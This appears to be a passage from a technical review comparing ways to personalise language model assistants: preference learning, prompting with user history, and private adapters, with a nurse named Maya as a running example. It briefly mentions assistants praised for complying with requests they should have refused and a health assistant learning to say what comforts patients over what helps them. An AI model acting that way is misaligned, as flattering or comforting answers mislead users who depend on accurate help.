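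PRISM-X also tested how well a model can simulate individual participants. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's survey answers. When it read the participant's conversations, it picked the same favourite as the participant 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 68.8% for participants' own consistency. Averaged over all participants, its ranking of the four models closely matched the human ranking. Kirk and colleagues conclude that simulated users can recover which model people like best overall, but not what one person will choose. PersonalLLM simulates users differently, so these percentages don't apply directly to it.

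### The first conversation

Even a system that can learn from only ten choices has no data on a new user, so it has to ask good questions or start from a good guess about the user's preferences. With prompting, Maya can instead type two sentences about herself.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method for choosing which questions to ask a user. CAPE learns which preferences tend to go together from other users' complete preference profiles, which someone has to collect first. If people who want reasons usually want sources too, Maya's answer about reasons also helps predict the answer about sources, so the system can ask about something else next. CAPE's predictions matched users' actual preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, and it needed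 between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer interactions.

A new service has no earlier users to learn from. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, instead ask a language model to estimate a new user's trade-offs, such as how much money an hour of their time is worth. They convert the estimate into starting weights for a model that predicts the user's choices, and later choices can correct those weights. On seven datasets of people's choices, predictions made before the first choice were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than with no starting information. The estimate was about as useful as survey data from 6 to 40 people, so a service would soon have enough data of its own to replace it. The method may work less well for choosing between answers, because a preference for answers that give reasons is harder to quantify than the value of money or time.

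The preferences a system has learned may stay accurate over time. When PRISM participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although most had started using language models much more often in the meantime. This doesn't show that Maya's old choices would still predict her new ones, because people's general principles may change less than their choices between particular answers.

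### Can ordinary use replace asking?

Users also show what they think of an answer without being asked. Maya might correct a draft, ask for a new version or complain in her next message.

Edits are probably the most informative of these signals. If the assistant drafts a note and Maya shortens it, her version can be the training target for an adapter. The two versions also form a preference pair, and the amount she changed roughly measures how far the draft was from what she wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) combines preferences, target texts and rewards drawn from edits. Its experiments used language models to simulate users. Some simulated users corrected everything they disliked, while others acted on only some of their preferences each time. Real users surely also leave some things uncorrected. Maya may fix a wrong dose and leave a clumsy sentence alone,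 so she doesn't necessarily like the text she leaves unchanged.

A user's request for a new answer suggests that something was wrong with the old one, but doesn't show what. If the user keeps the new answer, the system could record the two answers as a preference pair, but the user may only have wanted a second opinion.

Users often complain in conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages. Users rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake, corrected it or asked for something missing. They seldom gave praise, and some of that praise was for complying with requests the model should have refused. GPT-4o-mini, used to detect feedback automatically, missed nearly two-thirds of the messages that contained it. It is an old and small model,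 and a current one would probably find more.

The same researchers then had a stronger model write new answers that took the complaints into account, and trained on these. This helped on short questions but not on long and complicated ones. An answer written with the complaint in view beat one written from scratch 19% of the time when the judging model wasn't given the complaint, and 48% when it was.

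Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that poor judging has made this kind of feedback look less useful than it is. In their tests on real conversations, a large model dealt with the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. Yet when only the answer written with feedback solved the problem, the judging model preferred it just 34% of the time. These percentages are rough because the automatic check on whether an answer had solved a real complaint often disagreed with human annotators. In a cleaner test, with errors the researchers had planted, feedback raised the success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%.

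A correction that improves one answer may not reflect a lasting preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the feedback, and it judged that 47.9% should apply to everyone who asks the same question. They removed the rest, including feedback from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Such feedback could be useful for personalisation, but the system would need further evidence or a question to tell whether the user is vegan or, for example, has a vegan friend coming to dinner.

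Behaviour that contains no words is an even weaker signal of preference. PRISM-X recorded which of the four models each participant spoke to first after reading the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched the participant's stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Participants' scores and the prices they said they would pay for each model agreed on a favourite 72.3% of the time.

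People also seem to prefer being asked. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that use their stated judgements or preferences at 74.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from other information about them. They found chat history useful but felt its use gave them less control. An assistant could combine the two kinds of method by using implicit signals to decide when a question is worth Maya's time. If she has shortened three drafts in a row, it could ask whether she wants all her notes that short, and whether she wants its answers short too.

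## Why does only preference learning use subjective feedback directly?

Only preference learning optimises an objective that includes a person's judgement of the model's answers. Personalised prompting optimises nothing for the individual user, and personalised adaptation optimises the imitation loss, which depends only on the texts or labels the user produced. Both can handle ratings and corrections, but neither optimises for whether the user liked an answer.

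The claim that only preference learning uses subjective feedback directly is partly true by definition. If preference learning means fitting something to a person's judgements of answers, any method that does this counts as preference learning. The claim is still useful because people can easily assume that a system with a lot of data about Maya must be learning what she likes.

Liu and colleagues don't claim in their survey that only preference learning uses subjective feedback directly. In their definition, all three approaches use the same user data, including feedback and ratings.

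### Reversing one choice

One way to test the claim is to change a single judgement and see what else changes. Maya picked answer A, which was more detailed and less formal than answer B. Suppose she had picked B, and everything else she had written and done stayed the same. In the Bradley–Terry example with two weights, one step of training changes the weights by:

- step size × (1 − P(A)) × (A − B) if she picks A
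- −step size × P(A) × (A − B) if she picks B

P(A) is between 0 and 1, so the two updates always point in opposite directions, but their sizes can differ. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 0.8, picking A changes the weights by (0.1, −0.08) and picking B changes them by (−0.4, 0.32).

The imitation loss on Maya's notes has no term for her choice, so her choice doesn't change the loss or its gradient, and training produces the same adapter. A prompt built from her notes also stays the same.

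### What Maya writes and what she wants to read

Maya's notes show how she writes, but preference learning uses her choices, which show what she wants to read. If she asks why Mr Cole's dose is lower, an adapter trained on her notes will tend to answer only "The doctor halved it this morning", while a model trained on her choices will tend to add the reason.

The adapter's short answer is therefore wrong for her, even though the training worked. Training on more notes wouldn't help, because it would only reinforce the adapter's prediction that she stops early.

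Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, make the same distinction between tasks. When a system generates content for a user, it should match the user's writing, but when it answers a question, it should supply the information the user needs. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, point out that users read an assistant's answers rather than write them, so there is usually no user-written text to compare them with.

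Their own benchmark separates the two things completely. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their prompts, such as enthusiasm. A hidden table decides what kind of answer people with that trait prefer, and the researchers fill it at random for each run. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next. In the paper's notation:

p_u = C a_u

Here a_u lists the user's traits, C is the table and p_u lists the user's preferences. The entries of C average zero, so an assistant scores zero on average if it ignores the user or gives enthusiastic answers to enthusiastic people.

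To do better, a method has to learn the table from the scores that simulated users give to answers during training. The best method trained a classifier to read a new user's conversation history and choose one style instruction for the prompt. With Qwen-3.5-27B, this improved the score for 1.79 users for every user whose score it lowered, compared with no personalisation. The user's own writing helped only because the classifier had learned from other users' scores what such writing implied about preferences.

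Real people's reading preferences may well be connected to how they write. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews the mixed evidence for the old idea that people like a computer whose style matches theirs. In studies of scripted customer-service chatbots, an informal style felt warmer but didn't change people's overall ratings. Those ratings rose when the style fitted how people expected to be addressed. In a test of a working voice assistant, no reply style did best overall. Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics and style of a user's queries in Chatbot Arena together help predict which models that user prefers, but this combined result doesn't show how much the style contributes.

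People may approve of a text that doesn't closely resemble their own writing, even when it will go out under their name. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited drafts by a language model for tasks where personal style mattered to them. By an automatic measure, the edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' unaided writing. Yet participants often felt that the edited texts represented their style. Maya might likewise approve a draft that is a poor match by the imitation loss.

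You can't tell what a method learns from the word "preference" in a paper's title. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) infers "preferences" from texts the user wrote, and its evaluation concerns how those preferences would affect the user's writing. For Maya, such a method would correctly infer "prefers short, blunt sentences", but an assistant that applied this to its answers would make the same mistake as the adapter.

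### Feedback that goes into the prompt

Several methods use feedback without training the model on it. Some only store the feedback, while others also fit something to it.

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 state its understanding of each request along with its answer, so that users could correct misunderstandings. For example, when asked for a word similar to "good", the model answered "wood" and described it as a homophone. The user could reply that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning". The system stored the question with this correction and added the correction to the prompt when a similar question came up. Accuracy rose over time on all four tasks, although the researchers simulated the feedback.

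The user in this example corrects the model's understanding of the request, and doesn't have to judge the answer or even know the right one. Reversing the correction would change later prompts, but MemPrompt never estimates how much the user would like an answer, so it is personalised prompting.

**PAHF**, which stands for Personalized Agents from Human Feedback, keeps a separate memory of short notes for each user. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, designed it for agents that act on a user's behalf. It works in three steps:

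1. The agent searches the user's memory for relevant preferences. If a request is ambiguous and it finds nothing, it asks the user and stores the answer.
2. It acts on the request, using the notes it found.
3. If the user corrects it afterwards, a language model turns the correction into a note, which either updates a similar note or becomes a new one.

Corrections matter most when preferences change. An agent that has stored "likes Coke" doesn't ask, because its memory leaves no ambiguity, and it keeps bringing Coke to someone who now prefers Sprite. Liang and colleagues prove that, without corrections, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If the agent updates its memory after the first mistake following each change, it makes about one mistake per change.

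They tested this with simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. These are the success rates after the agents had adapted, on new tasks with no further feedback:

| | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions beforehand only | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Corrections afterwards only | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 68.8% | 70.3% |

On the household tasks, an agent that only asked questions beforehand did worse than one with no memory, because it relied on outdated notes. Corrections produced most of PAHF's advantage.

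The paper's stated objective is to minimise the number of actions the user wouldn't have wanted. PAHF rewrites notes and puts them in the input rather than fitting parameters or a reward to that number, so it is also prompting, even though it depends heavily on subjective feedback.

**PPT**, the Preference Pretrained Transformer, uses both prompting and preference learning. In *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) first train one shared model on choices from several groups of people. They use the direct preference optimisation loss, but also give the model earlier choices by the same group, so it learns to predict the next choice from a history of choices. For a new user, they keep the parameters fixed and add the user's rankings of answers to the input.

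PPT is preference learning while the developers train it, because reversing a person's choice in the training data would change the sign of the gradient. It is prompting when a new user arrives, because that user's choices change only the input.

Lau and colleagues tested PPT only with a six-layer transformer on a small artificial problem with three simulated groups and four possible responses per question. PPT earned higher rewards than merged models over 15 turns, but the test questions came from the training set. Lau and colleagues acknowledge the lack of experiments with large language models as a key limitation.

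*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to keep five written hypotheses about what the user wants, each with a weight. It fits these weights to the individual's choices without changing any of the model's parameters. After each choice, the model scores the candidate answers separately for each hypothesis, as if that hypothesis were true. The Bradley–Terry formula turns those scores into the probability of the user's actual choice, and the system multiplies the hypothesis's weight by that probability.

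For example, suppose there are two hypotheses about Maya, each with a starting weight of 0.5, and she chooses between answer A, which gives reasons, and answer B, which is brief.

| | "Wants reasons" | "Wants brevity" |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A, score of B | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Probability of picking A | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| New weight if she picks A | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| New weight if she picks B | 0.14 | 0.86 |

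If she had made the opposite choice, a different hypothesis would rank first. HyperTrace then summarises the hypotheses in a profile and adds it to the prompt. It therefore uses preference learning to fit the hypotheses to her choice, and prompting to change the answer.

Shen, Mao and colleagues tested it on 50 people from PRISM and 50 simulated users from another dataset, PersonaMem-v2. After 20 turns, it predicted 61.4% of choices correctly on PRISM and 37.7% on PersonaMem-v2. The next-best method, which keeps a running summary of the user's preferences in the prompt, predicted 54.4% and 30.4%.

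The weighting may not explain all of this lead. HyperTrace also skips turns that seem to contain no evidence of personal taste, such as greetings, and it skipped 49% of turns on PRISM. Without this filter, its accuracy fell to 50.5%, below that of the running summary. Better predictions also didn't change the answers much. On PRISM, HyperTrace's answers were only 0.07 points more similar, on a scale from 0 to 5, to the answer the user had picked than to the most similar rejected one.

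### Ratings, approved answers and edits

The imitation loss can also include subjective judgements, for example when an adapter learns to predict someone's star ratings. If Maya had given a kettle two stars instead of five, the training target would be different, and training would produce a different adapter.

But she rated the kettle, not anything the assistant wrote. If she had rated the assistant's answers instead, a model trained to predict her ratings would be a reward model, and using it to improve later answers would be preference learning. The same loss can therefore be used in either approach, depending on what the person rated and what the operator does with the prediction.

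An adapter trained on answers that the user approved is a harder case. Because Maya picked answer A, the operator could discard answer B and train the model to reproduce A. Her judgement affects the training only by selecting the text. The loss is calculated exactly as it would be for a note she wrote, and it doesn't include the answer she rejected. This is an indirect use of subjective feedback, and it is the main reason to keep the word "directly" in the claim.

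Edits can serve either approach. Training on Maya's final version is imitation, but if the operator optimises for drafts that she changes less, her judgement is part of the objective. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes PRELUDE, a framework that aims to reduce edits in this way. The two aims nearly coincide for notes in her own name, but she has little reason to edit answers to her questions.

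### Preference learning without human feedback

Using subjective feedback directly means that the judgement enters the objective, whether or not a person made it. A method trained on the simulated choices in P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM is therefore still preference learning, although it uses no human feedback from the user it serves. In the volunteer test of PReF by Shenfeld and colleagues, the base rewards were learned from simulated judgements and the personal weights from real ones.

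Model-written criticism can also replace choices between answers. In Salemi and Zamani's method, VAC, one model comments on another's answers, using the user's history and their explanation of what they wanted to know. The second model revises its answer and then trains on the revision. Human judges preferred VAC's answers in 44% of comparisons with the best earlier method, and the earlier method's in 23%. No person judged the answers during training, although the explanations came from real users.

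*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains separate adapters for styles such as "warm" and "concise". The feedback consists of a model's criticisms in one experiment and simulated students' replies in another. This is adaptation in that it trains adapters, but they learn from judgements of answers rather than from anything a user wrote.

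Simulated judgements may also differ from real people's preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with their personal memories and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose the answers with memories much more often than participants did. It predicted participants' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, even though it had access to the memories.

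Preference learning from that judge's choices, rather than from people's own, would train an assistant to mention personal details more than people want.

### How reliable are people's judgements?

A method that uses feedback directly also learns from the errors in it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again three days later and picked the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", though only 29 comparisons were in the "slightly better" group.

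These numbers don't mean that only 68% of the choices were right. Suppose a person has a lasting favourite in every pair and picks it with probability q each time. Two independent choices then match with probability:

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. A model that knew the person's taste perfectly would therefore predict about 80% of their choices. By the same calculation, it would predict 85% of the strong preferences and 71% of the slight ones. These estimates are rough because participants could also call two answers "about the same", which would count as a change if they did it the second time, and because their tastes or needs may have changed in three days.

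Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose inconsistently between answers they like almost equally. In the main part of the study, participants called the two answers about the same in 148 of 821 judgements. The researchers left ties and slight preferences out of their tests, keeping 291 clear choices. This gives cleaner data, but a personal assistant that did the same would have much less to learn from.

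A mistaken choice can have a large effect on a model that has learned the person's taste well. If the model gives Maya's favourite a probability of 0.9 and she clicks on the other answer by accident, the update is nine times as large as if she had picked her favourite. Over many choices, if she picks her favourite 80% of the time, the updates in the two directions cancel on average when the model predicts 80%.

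People may also give scores when they have no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in PRISM who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. PRISM's participants didn't see the number on the slider, which may explain small differences but is unlikely to explain a range of 90 points.

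Among the large differences, the researchers found 44 in which the prompt and answer were identical. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference to report. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions describe only cases with large differences, so they don't show how much of PRISM has this problem. But they support skipping greetings, as HyperTrace does, because a personal model can only learn noise from greetings.

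Some choices that seem inconsistent are reasonable responses to different situations. Gârbacea notes that the answers a person wants can change with urgency, expertise and the task. Maya may want reasons when she is planning a shift and a single line when a patient is bleeding. The system needs to record the situation along with each choice, because a model will serve her badly in an emergency if it treats the second choice as noise, and afterwards if it treats it as a lasting change.

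Asking people to describe their preferences in general isn't necessarily more reliable. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people said that urgency mattered most in deciding whether they wanted a model to draft something for them, but their choices in described situations depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Systems built on what people said about themselves did worse than simple systems that ignored it. The study is about when to offer a draft, not which answer people prefer, but it is a reason to check a profile Maya has written about herself against her actual choices.

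More data would not correct a judgement that is consistent but short-sighted. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients at the time instead of what helps them later. At 3 a.m., Maya might likewise pick a confident explanation of a dose change, then learn from the pharmacist in the morning that it was wrong. If she would make the same choice every night, a consistency test would not detect the problem.

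Asking for feedback later can help because the person then knows what the answer led to. PAHF's corrections work this way, and Liang and colleagues say they were inspired by research on judging with hindsight. An assistant could ask Maya about a few of the night's answers at the end of her shift, when she knows more but also wants to leave. If her later judgement differs from her first choice, the operator has to decide which one to train on, since the preference loss will fit either.

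## Does prompting or adaptation make better use of the same history?

An operator who has several hundred of Maya's notes could put the relevant ones in the prompt or train an adapter on all of them. Several teams have compared the two methods on the same users' histories. They measured how well a model reproduced what users wrote or chose, or how well it answered questions about the users. None of the teams asked the users whether they liked the output.

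The first systematic comparison, from 2024, strongly favoured retrieval. Salemi and Zamani, in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, on all seven LaMP tasks. To preserve privacy, they used only a user's own data to personalise the model for that user. Compared with no personalisation, retrieval improved the scores by 14.92% on average, private LoRA adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. These are some of the results, with the best setting for each method:

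| | No personalisation | Private adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification, accuracy | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Film tagging, accuracy | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 43.1% |
| Product rating, average error in stars | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Email subject, ROUGE-1 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Tweet paraphrase, ROUGE-1 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

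The retrieval results here come from a system that picks the best retriever for each request. With plain BM25, the average gain is about 9%, counting one measure per task, which is still much larger than the gain from the adapters.

Salemi and Zamani suspect that the adapters had too little data per user. On five of the seven tasks, users with longer histories were more likely to benefit from an adapter. Retrieval showed the opposite trend, perhaps because the right record is harder to find in a larger store. This analysis counted only whether each user's score rose or fell, not by how much, and left out the many users whose score didn't change.

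### Users with longer histories

The OPPU experiments gave private adapters better conditions, because the test users had long histories and the model, Llama-2-7B, could already do the task. For the version that used retrieval, Tan and colleagues also trained the model to use retrieved records. The two methods performed similarly. The private adapter did better than retrieval with a single record on four tasks, worse on two and equally well on one. It did worse on five of the seven tasks when compared with the best retrieval result from using one, two or four records, but choosing the number of records after seeing the results favours retrieval.

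In film tagging, the result depended on the number of records. Accuracy rose from 58.7% with one record to 62.2% with four. It was 60.0% with an adapter and 64.5% with an adapter and four records. In Sui and colleagues' own comparison under the same protocol, private adapters beat retrieval on five of six tasks, including film tagging, where accuracy was 61.9% against 55.2%. But their retrieval baseline was weaker on film tagging than any of the three that Tan and colleagues tested, and with four records it might have matched the adapters.

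The paper that introduced Profile-to-PEFT includes two further kinds of prompt, a written profile and the user's whole history. Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and retrieved two records per request:

| | Classification, average accuracy | Product rating, average error in stars | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50.5% | 0.452 | 32 ms |
| Two retrieved records | 50.7% | 0.553 | 45 ms |
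| Written profile | 56.5% | 0.371 | 67 ms |
| Whole history | 57.5% | 0.344 | 462 ms |
| Private adapter | 56.8% | 0.281 | 36 ms |

In classification, a model that reads the user's whole history in its prompt does about as well as one with an adapter trained on that history. Reading the history takes 13 times as long per request, though the adapter's time excludes training. In predicting ratings, the private adapter is clearly better, and including two retrieved reviews is worse than including none. Two reviews of similar products reveal little about how generous someone usually is, and the model may simply copy their star ratings. By contrast, *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) found that prompting with retrieved records clearly won on a task with a numerical answer. It argues that real records preserve a user's exact rating habits, which a written persona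 loses. Whether retrieval helps with ratings probably depends on whether the prompt contains enough records to show those habits.

For users unlike those in the training data, Tan and colleagues got better results on two tasks by putting the whole history in the prompt than by training private adapters, even though private training doesn't rely on other people being similar. On news sorting, the whole history raised accuracy from the unpersonalised model's 57.9% to 65.5%, while private adapters lowered it to 55.8%. On citation identification, the whole history also did better than no personalisation, and the adapters did slightly worse.

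### Eight examples and a small model

Phones are a harder setting for both methods, because the model must be small and the user may have few examples. A study by Google researchers from 2026, *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, tested two Gemma models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. For each test user, it set aside eight examples and compared four methods:

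- a shared adapter, trained on other users and not personalised;
- a shared adapter trained to read a user's examples in the prompt, with up to eight of them added;
- the first shared adapter with two further training steps on the user's examples;
- an adapter generated from the examples by a hypernetwork.

The tasks were to write product reviews, Reddit posts and titles for scholarly papers. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model with rank-4 adapters, where the loss is the average prediction error on the user's real text, so lower is better:

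| | Reviews, ROUGE-1 | Reviews, loss | Reddit, ROUGE-1 | Reddit, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 0.331 | 2.883 | 0.267 | 3.031 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.326 | 2.841 | 0.231 | 3.001 |
| Private training | 0.333 | 2.878 | 0.268 | 3.028 |
| Generated adapter | 0.341 | 2.885 | 0.277 | 3.047 |

Whether prompting or private training does better depends on the measure. Putting examples in the prompt gave a lower loss than private training in all 12 combinations of task, model and adapter rank. On ROUGE-1, however, private training scored higher in nine of the 12, and in eight cases prompting with examples scored lower than no personalisation.

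The loss is measured one token at a time, and the model always sees the user's real text up to that point. For ROUGE, the model has to write the whole text itself, so an early mistake affects everything after it. A small model may also copy material from the examples that doesn't belong in the new text. The researchers suggest that the prompted model's probabilities may be too concentrated on a few tokens, but making its choices more random didn't raise the score.

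This was a weak test of private training, because two steps on eight examples barely change an adapter. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that phone users often have few examples. Even so, private training improved ROUGE-1 for 60% of users on the two tasks in the table, compared with 77% and 79% for the generated adapter.

The generated adapters also depended on the right person's examples. When the researchers swapped users' examples on the review task, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.341 to 0.319, below the shared adapter's score. This is better evidence of personalisation than Tan and colleagues had for their hypernetwork, which kept most of its gain in classification when given a random profile.

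### Remembering facts about a person

So far the tasks have mostly tested users' habits, but retrieval is usually better at answering questions about what a user said or did.

*Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) compares retrieval and private LoRA adapters with its own method, which trains a small table of vectors for each user and leaves the language model frozen. A network shared by all users combines the table with each question to produce a soft prompt for that question. The comparison used the PersonaMem benchmark, which has 589 multiple-choice questions and 20 users, each with a conversation history of about 32,000 tokens. The adapters and the tables both learned from the raw conversations, with no practice questions.

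| Accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 36.8% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Retrieval | 31.9% | 42.4% | 44.5% |
| Private LoRA | 22.9% | 39.7% | 44.3% |
| Latent Personal Memory | 30.1% | 44.7% | 48.2% |

In the table, LoRA goes from 9 points behind retrieval to almost level as the model grows, but the retrieval figure for the largest model may be wrong. The paper gives retrieval's accuracy on each of the six types of question, and their average, weighted by the number of questions, is 48.4%, not the reported 44.5%. The same calculation reproduces the overall scores of the other three methods. If the scores for each type are right, retrieval is still 4 points ahead of LoRA on the 8B model and level with the new method.

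Those separate scores also differ by type of question. Retrieval scored 52.7% on recalling facts the user had shared, while LoRA scored 33.6%. LoRA did better on questions about why a user's preference had changed (74.7% to 64.8%) and on tracking how preferences changed (61.2% to 54.0%). A retriever that returns eight passages can miss steps in a long history, whereas training covers all of it.

On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations between two people, retrieval with Qwen3-8B scored 51.4%, LoRA 33.1% and the new method 33.3%. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt scored highest, at 71.1%, but this may work less well for very long histories. On a version of PersonaMem with 128,000 tokens per user, putting the whole history in the prompt did worse than Latent Personal Memory.

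An assistant should also recognise when it has never been told something. If Maya asks what she wrote about Mr Hale's allergies and she has written nothing, it should say there is no such note. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on 50 fictional users, with histories generated by a language model. Each user had six questions about something in their history and six about something plausible that wasn't there. Deng instructed the retrieval system to say that the subject hadn't come up if the passages weren't relevant, and tested LoRA with and without a similar instruction.

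| | Recognised facts in the history | Recognised that a fact was absent |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with the instruction | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Private LoRA | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Private LoRA, with the instruction | 70.7% | 53.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about how well LoRA recognised facts that were present. Its main results give the figures above, but an appendix gives 56.3% without the instruction and 42.0% with it. All of these figures are still higher than retrieval's 35.3%.

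Retrieval's 99.0% on absent facts makes it look better than it is, because a system that always said "we haven't discussed that" would score 100%. Retrieval also denied or missed nearly two-thirds of the facts that were present, and for Maya, a missed note could be as dangerous as an invented one. If both kinds of question count equally, retrieval was right 67% of the time, and LoRA with the same instruction 62%, or 48% by the appendix's figures. Retrieval still leads, but by much less than 99.0% against 8.7% suggests.

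### Writing like the user

LoRA did much better in Deng's test of style, which used real writers. For each of 50 people who had posted at least 50 short stories online, Deng held out five stories and measured how probable each method made their last 100 characters. Private LoRA raised the natural logarithm of the probability per token by 0.473, retrieval by 0.060 and the whole history in the prompt by 0.076. On average, LoRA made the author's actual next token about 60% more probable, and retrieval made it about 6% more probable. LoRA beat retrieval for every author.

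Part of this gain may be unrelated to the individual author. An adapter trained on someone's stories also learns how people write stories on that website, which the base model hadn't been trained to imitate. This effect can be large. In the Google study, training a shared adapter on other people's reviews cut the 1-billion-parameter model's loss from 3.566 to 2.883 before any personalisation. Private training then reduced it by only another 0.005, and examples in the prompt worked better. To separate the two effects, Deng would need to test each author's stories with an adapter trained on another author's stories.

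Blind comparisons of the generated endings supported LoRA less strongly. Two Claude models preferred the LoRA version in 60.3% and 67.5% of the comparisons they decided, but Amazon's Nova Premier preferred it in only 45.9%. Deng, judging blind, picked the LoRA version in 23 of 29 cases.

The style result also did not hold on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where LoRA's advantage over retrieval fell from 0.413 to 0.003. Retrieval's advantage over LoRA on absent facts, with the same instruction, grew from about 46 points to 79. Deng suspects that heavier training to follow instructions makes a model's style harder to shift, but the two models also differ in size and original training data.

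The paper's result on LaMP's product ratings is also hard to believe. Private LoRA was right 31.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for always guessing five stars. When Deng allowed only the digits 1 to 5 as output, accuracy rose to 100%. Bad formatting can't explain the rise, because only 34.2% of the original answers with a usable digit were right. Nobody can predict real people's star ratings perfectly from their reviews, so the test probably has an error, such as a leak of the correct answers. This is a single author's work, and other researchers should repeat the main results before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

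### Why facts and style come apart

The pattern fits how the two methods work. Retrieval copies a record into the input word for word, so the model can repeat a name or date exactly, even if it appears only once in the history. The model can also detect when the search has found nothing relevant.

Training changes the probability of every token the model might write. Maya leaves out "was" and "the" in nearly every note, so hundreds of examples teach the adapter to do the same. But only one note mentions Mr Hale's apixaban, so the adapter has to learn that fact from a few tokens among thousands. It also has no training examples where the right answer is that Maya hasn't said. Deng's adapters were trained only on examples with an answer, so they learned to give an answer even when the information was missing.

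Deng also found that some of the parameters that store facts also cause the model to invent them. Deng removed the adapter's changes from one part of the attention mechanism, which controls what earlier text the model uses, in layers 21 to 35 of 36. The adapter then recognised that a fact was absent 33 points more often, but recognised present facts 20 points less often. Removing the same kind of changes from earlier layers had almost no effect.

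This account also fits the ratings. How generous a person is with stars shows in all of their reviews, much like a writing style. Private adapters predicted ratings better than retrieval did in three of the four comparisons on LaMP, all except Salemi and Zamani's.

Tan and colleagues tested histories that contain nothing close to the request by keeping only each user's 100 least similar records. On citation identification, retrieval fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, below the model's 65.9% with no personalisation, while the private adapter stayed at 68.3%. On scholarly titles, retrieval again lost all its benefit, while the adapter kept some of its benefit. On tweets, however, retrieval remained ahead even with poorly matched records.

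### Size, length or task?

The type of task explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. Retrieval was better at recalling specific facts in both of Das and colleagues' benchmarks. Private adapters did best on broad habits when they had enough data. But the type of task can't explain why adapters helped so little with product ratings and film tags in Salemi and Zamani's tests and so much in Tan and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. On film tagging, the improvement was 0.1 points in Salemi and Zamani's tests and 12 points in Tan and colleagues' tests.

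Longer histories are the obvious explanation, and the trend across Salemi and Zamani's users supports it. But Tan and colleagues also used a different model and had already trained it on the task, so their adapters' training could focus entirely on the person. Nobody seems to have varied history length for both methods while keeping everything else the same.

Model size matters most among the smallest models. Without an adapter, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma's ROUGE-1 fell from 0.221 to 0.107 when it was shown a user's reviews, so it evidently couldn't use them. Larger models read long prompts much better, as the PersonaMem scores show. Commercial assistants run on far more capable models than the ones compared here, which all have 11 billion parameters or fewer. That probably favours prompting, at least for facts, but there isn't enough evidence in these studies to confirm it.

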